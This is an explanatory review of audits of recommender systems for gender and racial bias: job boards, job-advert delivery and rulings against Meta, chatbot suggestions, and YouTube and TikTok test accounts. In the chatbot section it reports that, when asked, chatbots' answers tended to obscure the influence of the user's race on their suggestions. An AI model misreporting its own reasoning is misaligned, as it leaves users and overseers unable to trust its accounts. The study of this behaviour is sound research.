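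During the first two weeks, when recruiters could find and view the profiles, the share of a profile's recommended jobs that its twin did not get rose from 9.7% to 12.2%, the largest jump in the experiment. Each recruiter view of a pair was associated with about one more unshared job per thousand recommendations afterwards, which suggests that the boards respond to recruiters. The gap in stereotypically female content also grew over those two weeks, but the increase could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.105).

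There is weaker evidence that the profiles' own applications affected their recommendations. After they began applying, the gap in female content grew from 0.07 to just over 0.10 standard deviations, as one would expect if the boards were using women's applications to shape women's recommendations. The gaps in pay, experience and firm size showed no clear trend. Because recruiters were also reacting to the profiles during these weeks, Zhang and Kuhn also compared the lists from just before and just after each batch of applications, when recruiters had only seconds to respond. No gap widened significantly, though this test could easily miss a small change. In the 2024 version of the paper, they concluded that there was essentially no evidence of a feedback loop, but in the 2025 version they say that applications appear to widen the gap in female content. I would not put much weight on either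 conclusion.

The profiles also accepted whatever the boards offered, so the experiment shows only what happens to someone who follows the recommendations.

### When different lists look like different choices

The female profiles in this experiment applied to jobs with more female-typed wording and slightly lower pay, although they had no preferences. The application records therefore resemble the clicks in World 2, where women clicked more make-up videos only because the site showed them more. Zhang and Kuhn conclude that recommendations can make men and women appear to choose stereotypical jobs when they are just looking at different vacancies.

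Men's and women's job preferences also differ. Zhang and Kuhn cite several studies in which women were more willing than men to give up pay for flexible hours. Because 87.6% of the recommended jobs were the same for men and women, recommendations on these boards could explain only a small part of a large gap in applications, at least among people who already know which occupation they want.

Guessing preferences from gender also helps a woman who wants regular hours find them sooner, but it makes the search harder for a woman who doesn't care about hours and wants to lead a sales team. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that job boards ask job seekers directly about preferences such as schedules and travel, which would serve both women better.

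### Recommendations compared with applications and hires

An audit with fictitious profiles cannot show whether a recommender is more gendered than the people who use it. *Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison with records from the French public employment service. It studied MUSE, a recommender trained on about 240,000 past hires that was not in use at the time. MUSE received job seekers' work history, number of children and many other details, but not their gender. A separate model could predict gender from some of these details with about 88% accuracy.

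The team first looked at the top recommendation for everyone registered in one week of 2022. Women's top recommended job paid 2.3% less than men's and offered 2.9 fewer hours a week. It was also 41 percentage points less likely to be in a male-dominated occupation, meaning one where women are under 20% of job seekers.

Much of this could simply reflect what people had asked for. Bied and colleagues therefore kept only men and women with reasonably similar files and estimated the gap that remained after accounting for qualifications and search criteria:

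$$Y = \mu_0(Z) + \tau G + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is a feature of the recommended job, $Z$ is the job seeker's qualifications and stated criteria, $\mu_0(Z)$ is the average of $Y$ for men with the same $Z$, and $G$ is 1 for women. The gap that remains between women and men with the same $Z$ is $\tau$. It was 0.4% for pay, 0.4 hours a week for working time, and 3 percentage points for the share of recommended jobs in male-dominated occupations.

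They then compared the recommendations with what people did. The table shows the remaining gaps, women minus men, for job seekers who later found work. The two columns for MUSE differ because only some of these job seekers had applications on record.

| | Applications | MUSE, same people | Hires | MUSE, same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1.2% | −1.1% | −1.0% | −0.5% |
| Hours per week | −1.2 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
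| Male-dominated occupation (points) | −14.2 | −6.7 | −14.1 | −5.8 |
| Distance from home (km) | −4.3 | +0.5 | −1.7 | +0.5 |

Compared with applications and hires, MUSE's recommendations did not widen the gender gaps in pay, hours or occupation, and they roughly halved the occupation gap. This comparison is similar to bias disparity. Narrowing a gap does not always help women, however. Women applied to jobs closer to home than men did, and MUSE recommended jobs slightly further away. Women's recommendations also matched their own search criteria a little less well than men's did.

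Both baselines reflect more than people's choices. Hires depend on employers as well as applicants, and applications depend on which vacancies people came across. If a woman never listed "mechanic" as a desired occupation because nobody ever suggested it to her, adjusting for her search criteria hides this earlier influence.

Bied and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps. They trained a second network to guess gender from MUSE's internal description of each job seeker and vacancy, and penalised MUSE whenever the guesses were good:

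$$\min\; L_{\text{hires}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{gender}}$$

Here $L_{\text{hires}}$ is MUSE's error in predicting hires, $L_{\text{gender}}$ is the second network's error in guessing gender, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second error counts. Without the penalty, MUSE's top 20 recommendations included the job that the person got in 35.1% of cases. With the heaviest penalty, this fell to 33.5%, and the drop was slightly larger for women (1.8 points) than for men (1.3 points).

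The lightest penalty produced nearly all the benefit. It cut the gap in male-dominated occupations from 23.6 points to 4.5, before adjusting for search criteria, and accuracy fell only to 34.6%. Penalties up to a thousand times heavier reduced accuracy further without narrowing that gap any more. With the lightest penalty, the second network could still predict gender correctly 85% of the time, so recommendations can become much less gendered while gender remains easy to infer.

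Like other tests on replayed records, these do not count it as a success when MUSE recommends a job that a woman would have taken if she had seen it. Bied and colleagues have the opposite worry, that people may ignore less stereotyped recommendations. If they do, accuracy falls and inequality does not change.

### Who sees a job advert

On a social network, researchers can also act as advertisers. They buy a job advert, let the platform choose who sees it, and check who saw it. The results are harder to interpret than those from a job board, because the advert competes with adverts for unrelated products such as shoes and holidays.

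Imagine a platform that fills each space with whichever advert is worth most to it, calculated as the price per click times the predicted chance of a click. A job advert pays €1 per click. It could reach mostly men for at least three reasons:

| Cause | Value of job advert (women / men) | Value of best rival (women / men) | Who sees the job advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction prices | 2 cents / 2 cents | 3 cents / 1 cent | Men only |
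| Predicted clicks | 1 cent / 3 cents | 2 cents / 2 cents | Men only |
| Who is online | 2 cents / 2 cents | 1 cent / 1 cent | Everyone, but 70% of users that day are men |

In the first row, the platform predicts that women and men will be equally interested in the job, but shops pay more to reach women. In the second, it predicts that men will click three times as often as women. That prediction may come from the advert's first viewers or from past clicks on similar adverts, so it can reinforce itself. If women rarely see the advert, the platform collects little data that could correct its estimate for them.

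Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found that women were less likely than men to see the job adverts they placed on Facebook, according to Zhang and Kuhn's summary of the study. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed this to the higher price of retail advertising aimed at women, which could explain the result without any stereotype about jobs. Ali and colleagues (2019) also bought job adverts on Facebook to see how the platform's own optimisation divides the audience between men and women.

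An advert's audience can also reflect who is qualified for the job. If more men than women have trained as mechanics, an advert for a mechanic could reach mostly men because the platform showed it to qualified people. Imana and colleagues (2021) addressed this by pairing adverts for jobs that need similar skills. One pair, as Zhang and Kuhn describe it, was selling jewellery and selling cars. Suppose women make up 55% of the audience for the jewellery advert and 35% for the car advert. A shortage of qualified saleswomen cannot easily explain the 20-point difference. Retail prices and the mix of people online cannot easily explain it either, as long as the two adverts run at the same time with the same budget and target audience.

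Zhang and Kuhn object that pairing controls for qualifications only loosely, because the researchers don't know how qualified each viewer is. Pairing also doesn't control for differences in interest. Women may be keener than men to sell jewellery, and a platform that predicts clicks will pick that up. The studies of Chinese job boards rule out this explanation by using fictitious profiles, but audits of adverts shown to real people can't.

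### Rulings on Meta's job adverts

Two European equality bodies have ruled on this kind of evidence since the start of 2025. Both cases arose from tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which advertised real vacancies on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), reports that the adverts used gender-neutral pictures and wording. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher.

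Auction prices alone could not produce this pattern. If retail advertising made women more expensive to reach, it would push every job advert towards men, but the teaching adverts went to women. The platform must also have been responding to something about the jobs. The adverts were not paired, however, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the skew came from stereotyped predictions and how much from actual differences in training and interest.

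In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in indirect discrimination, which means that a seemingly neutral practice puts one gender at a disadvantage. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the Global Witness tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut but did not. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its advertising software for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

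According to MediaLaws, Meta accepted that gender can be among the data its software uses, but said it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. That rule limits whom an employer can select, but not whom the software then selects from the remaining audience. Meta also argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The tests had also found differences by age, but a lawyer for one of the complainants told Anadolu Ajansı that the Institute did not find age discrimination.

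In France, the Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender and called this indirect sex discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog gave Meta three months to report what it would do in response, but Meta rejected the ruling.

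### Chatbots that respond to who is asking

People now ask chatbots for the kind of suggestions that job boards and feeds provide. A chatbot uses everything in the prompt, so a passing detail about the user can change the suggestions as much as the request does. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested this for race in the United States by sending about 120,000 invented requests for university or neighbourhood suggestions to seven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced these, so the effect sizes may have changed.

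Some requests gave no clue to the user's race. Others used features of a dialect, mentioned something associated with a racial group, or stated the user's race outright, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". The researchers then averaged the share of people of the user's race across the places suggested:

$$\text{Mean share}(R,g) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \frac{\text{people of group } g \text{ in } r}{\text{all people in } r}$$

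If a chatbot suggests three universities where 80%, 10% and 6% of students are Black, the mean share for a Black user is 32%.

This share rose clearly when users said they were Black, Hispanic or Asian. Many people would call that good service, since someone who mentions being Black when asking about universities may well want to hear about historically Black colleges. Mentioning an activity or organisation associated with a racial group also raised the share consistently, though by less, and dialect had a slight effect in some cases. These effects are more troubling. A student who volunteers with a charity in Black neighbourhoods, for example, may not be Black and has not asked for a Black college.

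This may happen less often in ordinary use than in the test. Kantharuban and colleagues got their clues by prompting the tested models to list things associated with each race, then removed any that overlapped or were too obvious. Real users will often mention things less strongly associated with race.

The descriptions of the suggested places also varied. When only the dialect differed, university suggestions put more emphasis on lenient admissions for Hispanic users and on chances to work part-time for Black users. The researchers drew these themes from the twenty words most associated with each group. Every group would have a top twenty even if the differences between groups meant little, so these examples are weaker evidence than the mean shares.

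Leaving out all signs of race removed the stereotypes but did not make the suggestions neutral. The default answers were close to what White users got when they stated their race. White users therefore got much the same list whether or not they mentioned race, while other users had to say more about themselves to get suggestions that fitted them as closely. Saying more could also make the suggestions very narrow. The neighbourhoods that one Llama model suggested to Black users contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities in the test, compared with over half for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

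Kantharuban and colleagues also asked each chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its suggestions. The answers tended to obscure the influence that the researchers had found by comparing prompts. A user with only one conversation has no second list to compare, so they are unlikely to notice the influence.

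## Audits of video feeds with gendered test accounts

Video feeds are harder to audit for gender than job boards, because TikTok and YouTube choose videos mostly based on what an account watches. To make an account look male or female, researchers usually have to give it typically male or female viewing habits, and those habits can change the feed whether or not the software infers a gender.

### Inventing a viewer

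Researchers run test accounts, usually with automated software, to see what a platform recommends. They register each account with a name, an email address, a date of birth and sometimes a gender, and may route its traffic through another country to get that country's videos. The account can then send the platform signals by searching for topics, finishing, skipping, rewatching or liking videos, and following their creators.

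*AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real TikTok data which found that the platform personalised 30% to 50% of what people saw, and that liking and following led to the most personalisation. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran audits from three years earlier and found that the situation had changed significantly. Data obtained under European privacy law also suggested that the recommender sometimes ignored explicit actions, such as likes. An audit could therefore conclude that liking has no effect when the platform had ignored the test account's likes.

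Platforms also remove accounts that look automated. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes bots that logged out for 20 to 30 minutes after every hundred or so videos to seem more human. TikTok still removed the control bots, which had no particular interests and were meant to show what the feed contains when a user signals no preferences.

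### Cars and gaming, style and blogs

Tan, Zhang and colleagues ran 160 automated accounts for *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, published in April 2026. The 80 "male-coded" accounts watched videos about cars, sport and gaming. The 80 "female-coded" accounts watched how-to and style videos and videos in YouTube's People & Blogs category. The researchers chose these categories based on earlier research and audience statistics on what men and women watch. All the accounts also watched news and politics.

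Each account started with ten seed videos, eight from its gendered categories and two from news and politics. The software then followed YouTube's recommendations for 150 steps. At each step, it recorded the recommended videos and clicked one, choosing from the gendered categories 80% of the time and from news and politics 20% of the time. The accounts received 509,336 recommendations, of which 78,728 were political. The study measured which political videos YouTube recommended, not whether they contained stereotypes.

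The table shows averages for the last 50 steps.

| | Female-coded | Male-coded | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all recommendations** | | | |
| Political videos | 17.2% | 13.4% | 0.009 |
| The account's own gendered categories | 48.1% | 53.0% | 0.010 |
| **Share of political videos** | | | |
| Law and crime | 9.4% | 17.8% | <0.001 |
| Defence | 17.3% | 24.5% | 0.04 |
| International affairs | 15.1% | 11.4% | 0.009 |
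| Culture and arts | 8.1% | 4.9% | 0.003 |
| Ideologically neutral | 70.9% | 63.3% | 0.02 |
| Left-leaning | 18.0% | 22.9% | 0.07 |
| Right-leaning | 12.5% | 11.5% | 0.50 |

The difference in crime videos is the most convincing. Tan and colleagues compared 21 political issues and found eight differences with a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. If we divide that threshold by 21 to account for the number of comparisons, only the differences for crime and the environment remain significant. Environmental videos made up 2.9% of political recommendations for female-coded accounts and 1.0% for male-coded ones.

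The gaps look smaller as a share of the whole feed. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 2.4 crime videos per hundred recommendations for male-coded accounts and 1.6 for female-coded ones. For defence, the two figures are almost the same, at 3.3 and 3.0, because the female-coded accounts got more political videos overall.

Male-coded and female-coded accounts showed no clear difference in right-leaning videos, and if anything the male-coded accounts got more left-leaning ones. This doesn't fit the common worry that young men's feeds push them to the right. A language model, GPT-5 mini, labeled ideology from video titles and agreed with human coders on 93.1% of a checked sample. However, the three ideology shares for female-coded accounts add up to 101.4%, and averages over the same accounts can't total more than 100%, so small differences here deserve little weight.

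Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin were prominent in the video titles shown to both groups. Male-coded accounts saw relatively more mentions of the US immigration agency ICE, the Department of Justice and the MAGA movement. Female-coded accounts more often saw mentions of Chinese political figures and institutions, and of outlets such as Business Insider and PBS NewsHour.

The male-coded accounts also had more political videos in common. Tan and colleagues linked two accounts if both had received more than 20 of the same political videos. This linked 29% of possible pairs among the male-coded accounts and 20% among the female-coded ones. Randomly relabelling the accounts rarely produced a difference this large (p = 0.003).

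They then sorted the linked accounts into communities and found that a community's clicks predicted a member account's next recommendations about as well as the account's own clicks did. They take this as evidence that recommendations spread along community boundaries. But they had grouped accounts that received the same videos, so some of this result comes from how they formed the communities.

### What this design can say about gender

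Nadia, whose history in the first example was mostly sport, would have counted as male-coded in this study. If $Y(b,g)$ is some feature of the feed for an account with viewing habits $b$ and gender $g$, the YouTube audit and the job-board audit estimate different things:

$$\underbrace{Y(b_{\text{style}},\,g) - Y(b_{\text{cars}},\,g)}_{\text{YouTube}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{Y(b,\,\text{female}) - Y(b,\,\text{male})}_{\text{job boards}}$$

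Tan and colleagues varied only the accounts' viewing habits. The accounts kept clicking on gendered categories 80% of the time throughout all 150 steps. By the start of the last 50, each male-coded account had made about 80 clicks on cars, sport and gaming, or each female-coded account on style and blogs, plus about 20 on news. YouTube could have produced every difference in the table from these clicks without estimating the viewer's gender.

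Some of the differences may reflect overlap between political topics and the other videos the accounts watched. Male-coded accounts got more political videos about transport (4.5% against 2.7%), which is unsurprising for accounts that watch car videos. Clips of police chases and military hardware might similarly explain part of the crime and defence gaps. People & Blogs videos may also be closer to news commentary than gaming videos are, which would help explain why the female-coded accounts got more politics.

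One way to separate habits from gender would be to cross them:

| | Watches cars, sport and gaming | Watches style and blogs |
|---|---|---|
| Registered as a woman | A | B |
| Registered as a man | C | D |

Comparing accounts that have the same viewing habits but different registered genders would isolate the effect of registered gender. The effect of habits could be measured by comparing accounts with the same registered gender but different habits. It would also help to compare accounts that watch only car videos with accounts that watch only gaming videos. If the political videos shown to these two groups differed as much as those shown to the male-coded and female-coded groups, we would learn little from the gender labels.

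The audit is still relevant to real men and women, because their habits differ on average, but it exaggerates the likely gap between them. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women had the male-coded habits and everyone else had the female-coded ones. The difference in crime's share of political videos would then be about 1.7 points, which is 20% of the measured 8.3. Real viewers also mix categories, which would probably narrow the gap further.

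### A simulated gap from a neutral start

Tan and colleagues added a simulation to show how such differences could arise. Each simulated account has a male or female label and a vector of interest in 21 political issues. The interests start at random, with no difference between the groups. The software then calculates how similar accounts $i$ and $j$ are, and uses the result to decide whose interests will influence $i$'s recommendations:

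$$S_{ij} = \cos(x_i, x_j) + \beta\,\delta(g_i,g_j), \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{S_{ik}/\tau}}$$

Here $x$ is an account's vector of interests, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two accounts have the same label and 0 if not, so the bonus for a shared label is $\beta$. The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly the software favours the most similar accounts. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.05, an account with the same label is $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely to be chosen as an equally similar account with the other label. If $\tau$ is 0.5 instead, it is only 1.2 times as likely.

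After each round, an account's interest in an issue grows most if the account and its sources were already strongly interested in that issue. Over 150 rounds, the two groups move apart.

The interests start out neutral, but the software has a built-in bonus for a shared label. This bonus is a reasonable stand-in for the similarity between accounts that watch the same kinds of videos, and the result shows that a small preference can grow into a large separation. Tan and colleagues also report that the simulation reproduces the differences in issues they found on YouTube. However, the simulation can explain why two groups separate but not why the male-coded accounts got more crime videos, because its equations treat all 21 issues alike. Averaged over many runs, neither group should get more crime videos than the other.

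### Feeds for invented teenagers

Between September and December 2026, several organisations published tests that looked directly for sexist or stereotyped videos:

- The girls' rights charity Plan International UK tested TikTok with accounts for both girls and boys, as it describes in *TikTok's drip-feed of misogyny forces boys and girls into separate online worlds* (2026).
- The Danish government commissioned a study of young men's TikTok feeds from the Center for Digital Pædagogik and the analysis firm Analyse & Tal. The newspaper B.T. reported the results in *Unge mænd møder kvindefjendsk indhold efter få minutters scrolling* (2026).
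- The Italian branch of the charity ActionAid tested Instagram for *Suggerito per te* (2026).
- The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly named the Center for Countering Digital Hate, investigated "looksmaxxing" on TikTok for a report called *The Looks Trap*. Looksmaxxing means trying to improve one's appearance, sometimes by dangerous methods. The group summarises its findings in *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, and Faisal (2026) describes the design in a news report for the technology site Paktechstan.

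| | Plan, UK | Danish study | ActionAid, Italy | *The Looks Trap* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 6 girls and boys aged 13–16 | 8 men aged 16–19 | 4, at least one male and one female | 6 boys aged 13, in the US, UK and Ireland |
| Signals | Engaged with interests such as football, gaming, dance and music | Searched for and engaged with fitness, dating, investing and gaming, then scrolled | Two accounts searched, watched and liked; two only scrolled | Paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle |
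| Duration | Up to 20 minutes a day for 5 days | 1 hour of scrolling | At least 7 sessions | 2 hours |
| Comparison | Girls with boys | No female accounts | Male with female; active with scroll-only | First hour with second |
| First item | Feeds "clearly gendered" within 20 minutes | Manosphere video after 3 minutes on average, 21 seconds at the fastest | "Alpha male" video after 1 min 25 s; openly misogynistic one after 9 min 45 s | Harmful looksmaxxing within 8 minutes on one account |

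These tests differ most in how the accounts responded to sexist videos. Plan's researchers never searched for harmful content or interacted with it, according to the charity's *Tackling online harm*. Boys' accounts still received misogynistic videos and videos glorifying wealth and physical strength, while girls' accounts received videos promoting unrealistic beauty standards and luxury lifestyles. This is fairly good evidence that people can get such videos without seeking them out.

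ActionAid's two active accounts watched sexist videos to the end and liked them. By the seventh session, 47 of the 50 videos recommended to the male account promoted rigid gender roles or discriminatory messages. ActionAid Italia emphasises that misogynistic content reaches people who never looked for it. The first "alpha male" video supports this, because it appeared when the account had searched only for football and liked five videos. The figure of 47 out of 50 reflects recommendations made after the account had repeatedly liked sexist videos.

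De Juliis (2026), in *A un ragazzo bastano 9 minuti per trovare il primo video sessista*, similarly notes that the test measured how quickly the software responded to a particular sequence of signals. Silvia Semenzin, who co-wrote the report, told De Juliis about one borderline post that called women a distraction and urged men to stay disciplined. After the account interacted with it, openly hostile posts appeared by the third round.

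The girls' content that Semenzin describes was less hostile but still prescriptive, with videos about cleaning, diets and botox. It would be interesting to know how much of this the scroll-only accounts also received, since they gave Instagram much less information.

Only the British and Italian tests included both male and female accounts, and those accounts may have differed in interests as well as gender. One of Plan's accounts was for a 13-year-old girl interested in music, dance and drama, according to Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’*. If the boys' accounts followed football and gaming instead, the difference in interests could explain the separate "online worlds". A girl's account that liked only football would have been a useful comparison.

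*The Looks Trap* has no matching test of girls. The same group's *What I Wish I'd Never Seen* reports that one in nine YouTube recommendations to young girls contained harmful eating-disorder content, but it covers a different platform and kind of content.

*Recommending Toxicity*, an earlier Dublin City University audit, used stronger controls for one part of this problem. On TikTok and YouTube Shorts, it included boys' accounts that looked for either typical interests, such as sport and gaming, or manosphere content, and a blank account that looked for nothing in particular. The blank account helps show what a platform recommends by default, and comparing the other accounts helps distinguish the effect of an ordinary interest from that of seeking out the manosphere.

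### What "within minutes" measures

The time before the first sexist video appears is easy to report but hard to interpret. If a share $p$ of the videos in a feed are sexist and arrive at random, the chance of seeing at least one among the first $n$ is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The first openly misogynistic video shown to ActionAid's male account was the 122nd. If one video in a hundred were misogynistic and Instagram did not personalise the feed, an account would have a 71% chance of seeing one by then. The fastest result in a group of accounts is even weaker evidence of personalisation. At the same rate, there is a 55% chance that at least one of eight accounts would see such a video among its first ten. The Danish average of three minutes is therefore more informative than the fastest account's 21 seconds.

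Times reported in minutes also depend on how quickly an account scrolls, so reports should give the number of videos too. ActionAid's account scrolled through 122 videos in 9 minutes and 45 seconds, less than five seconds each. Baumann and colleagues estimate that 200 TikTok videos take about an hour and a half, or 27 seconds each. At that pace, the same 122 videos would take 55 minutes. The *Looks Trap* accounts received 6,781 posts in two hours of testing. If all six scrolled for the full two hours, each received a post about every 6.4 seconds, or about 75 posts in eight minutes.

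Researchers also need to decide what counts as a stereotyped video. "Alpha male" advice, an expensive skincare routine and open contempt for women differ widely. A coder who knows that an account belongs to a "boy" may also be quicker to see a fitness video as a message about masculinity, so counts would be more reliable if coders did not know which account had received each video.

### How quickly TikTok follows an interest

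Baumann and colleagues measured TikTok's response to a signal of interest more carefully, though with harmless topics. They ran 42 bots in the United States between June and August 2024 and published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok*, in EPJ Data Science in February 2026. Some bots were assigned an interest in gaming, some in food, and some in both. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags against the bot's interests. If they matched, the bot liked the video, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, it moved on after 5% to 10% of the video.

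| Bot's interest | Videos before the feed clearly shifted, on average | Matching share of all videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% |

The researchers compared these shares with two baselines. The first was the rate of matching videos before the feed shifted. This baseline probably exaggerates the increase, because the software located the shift by searching for a point where a low rate became a high one. The second was how often a topic appeared for bots with a different interest. In five of the gaming runs, for example, food made up only 2.3% to 3.6% of videos, compared with 52.3% for the food bots. Gaming videos left less room for food in those feeds, but that could explain only a small part of the difference.

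After the shift, the mix was fairly steady. A gaming video followed another gaming video 68.4% of the time and followed a different kind of video 67% of the time, so the next recommendation hardly depended on the last one. If $a$ is the chance of a match after a non-match and $b$ is the chance of a match after a match, the long-run share of matches is:

$$\frac{a}{a+(1-b)} = \frac{0.67}{0.67+0.316} \approx 68\%$$

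About a third of the feed was still on other topics, even though the bots liked every match and skipped everything else.

The feeds of the bots with both interests were 49% gaming and 18% food. The bots treated the two topics alike, but they could like only what TikTok showed them, so more gaming videos led to more gaming likes. Gaming may also be more common on TikTok or easier for the software to recognise. Someone like Nadia, with two equal interests, could therefore get a feed dominated by one of them for reasons unrelated to gender. Baumann and colleagues registered all their bots as male, so their study cannot show whether the response differs for women.

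Their results make some of *The Looks Trap* less surprising. In the second hour, seven in ten posts recommended to the boys' accounts were about body image or looksmaxxing, close to the 67% that the gaming bots got. TikTok may have treated body image much as it treats any topic a user likes. That response is harmless for gaming but could be dangerous for a 13-year-old anxious about his body.

The increase in suicide and self-harm content is harder to explain as the system simply following users' interests, at least if the accounts engaged only with videos about appearance. The Center for Countering Digital Harm found 19 times as many such recommendations after it simulated worsening body anxiety. Faisal describes this increase as being from the first hour to the second, so the stronger signals coincided with more time on the app. The multiple is also much weaker evidence if the first hour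 contained one such post than if it contained ten.

### From a test account to a teenager

TikTok objected that *The Looks Trap* used only six accounts and did not reflect how real teenagers use the app. It also pointed to the safety features on teenagers' accounts and the keyword filters available to parents. The small sample is a good reason to doubt estimates of how often boys see such content, but it does little to weaken the finding that the content was available to a 13-year-old's account, because one account is enough to show that a safeguard failed.

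Whether moderation failed depends partly on who applies the rules. The Center for Countering Digital Harm judged that one in four posts in the second hour broke TikTok's own policies. When Plan International UK reported self-harm and suicide content in a separate test, TikTok found no breach in any case. TikTok had not responded to the Danish news agency Ritzau by its deadline, and De Juliis quotes no reply from Instagram's owner, Meta.

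The Danish study also analysed a year of TikTok viewing by 29 men and boys aged 15 to 22, which allows a rare comparison between test accounts and real people. The researchers identified an average of five or six manosphere videos a week in the real viewing data, while the test accounts were shown their first after about three minutes on average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the three-minute average measures only the wait for the first video and does not imply that a typical young man sees 20 an hour. The researchers call the weekly figure a minimum, since they could not identify every relevant video, and the 29 volunteers do not represent young Danish men in general.

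Real viewers also respond in ways that the test accounts did not. A boy who gets an "alpha male" video might laugh at it, skip it, send it to a friend or rewatch it, and each reaction could change what he sees next. He might also have searched for such videos if TikTok had never recommended one, but a test account cannot show what he would have looked for. Researchers can make the account more realistic by training it on a real person's viewing history, but they still have to decide how it will respond to a video that person never saw.

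## Bots that copy real users, and cloned accounts

Researchers can make a bot replay a real person's viewing history, rather than an invented one, and then change one thing. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* to test whether YouTube's recommendations push people towards partisan political videos. They did not measure stereotypes. The histories they copied date from October 2021 to December 2022, and the bots ran in early 2023, so the results apply to YouTube at about that time.

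### Four bots with the same past

The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen records. For each person they copied, the researchers took 120 videos that the person had watched in a row. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60, with watch times and pauses half as long as the person's. At that point, YouTube had the same viewing record for all four. For the next 60 videos, each bot did something different. The scores in this table are invented:

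| Bot | What it watches next | Average score | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The person's own next 60 videos | 0.20 | |
| Up next | The first video in the sidebar | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random sidebar | Any of the top 30 in the sidebar | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Random homepage | Any of the top 15 on the homepage | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A video's score is the partisanship of its channel. The average is zero, positive scores lean right, and the standard deviation is 0.08. The researchers count anything above 0.16 as far right. They estimate the person's preference by subtraction:

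$$\hat y^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{control}} - y^{\text{rule}}$$

The person in the table watched videos that averaged 0.20, and the bot that always took YouTube's first suggestion averaged 0.10. The estimated preference is therefore 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. A negative result would mean that the bot's videos were, on average, further right than the person's.

The team copied 125 histories and ran most of them more than once, because YouTube gives identical accounts slightly different recommendations. This produced 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos each. Of the 125 histories, 93 contained a lot of far-right content. Such histories made up 1.12% of the larger sample, so a random draw of 125 would have included one or two.

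### More moderate videos, on average

Under all three rules, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the people they had copied. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the viewer's history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found similar results for far-left viewers. Subscribing the bots with the heaviest far-right histories to their three most visited channels made little difference.

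The paper's main estimates of preference are 0.029 for the up-next rule, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage, or between 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations. These are regression intercepts, not average gaps, so they give the predicted gap for an account that watched no centrist, right-leaning or far-right videos in the first phase. The slope for far-right videos is more informative. Each far-right video in the first 60 raised the predicted gap by 0.002 or 0.003, so 20 would add about 0.04 to 0.06, at least half a standard deviation.

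A lower score does not necessarily mean more moderate politics. Nearly half of the 24,871 histories in the larger sample contained less than a minute of news, and the scores cover many kinds of channels. If music channels score near zero, a bot that drifts from far-right commentary to music videos will look more moderate. Such drift may be common. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of YouTube's short videos in which the recommendations quickly moved from political disputes to entertainment.

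### What the subtraction leaves in

In the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi reads too much into the gap by saying that it corresponds to "an intrinsic preference of users". The control bot repeats what a person watched on YouTube, including recommended videos. If the person clicked a far-right video because it appeared in the sidebar, that click raises the control score and so counts as preference. In the 2023 preprint, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a better name for the control score, the user's "experience" on the platform.

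To measure influence, the researchers would need to know what the same person would have watched without the recommendations. The rule-following bots instead show what happens when nobody exercises any choice. If the person in the table would have averaged 0.12 with only a search box and links from other sites, then recommendations raised that person's score by 0.08, to 0.20, even though a bot that follows them blindly ends up at 0.10. This can happen if most of the sidebar is mild and the person picks out the few far-right videos in it, so that the increase depends on both the recommendations and the person's taste.

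Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the person's taste. If a year of recommendations had created an interest in far-right videos, as last year's feed created a taste for make-up in World 3, the 60 replayed videos would pass that interest on to all four bots. The study takes people's tastes at the start of the replay as given. The same limitation applies to its result on "bursts", in which someone watched several far-right videos in quick succession. The gap between the person and the bots was larger after a burst, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that bursts signal a change in the person's preferences. That may be right, but a recommendation could have started the burst.

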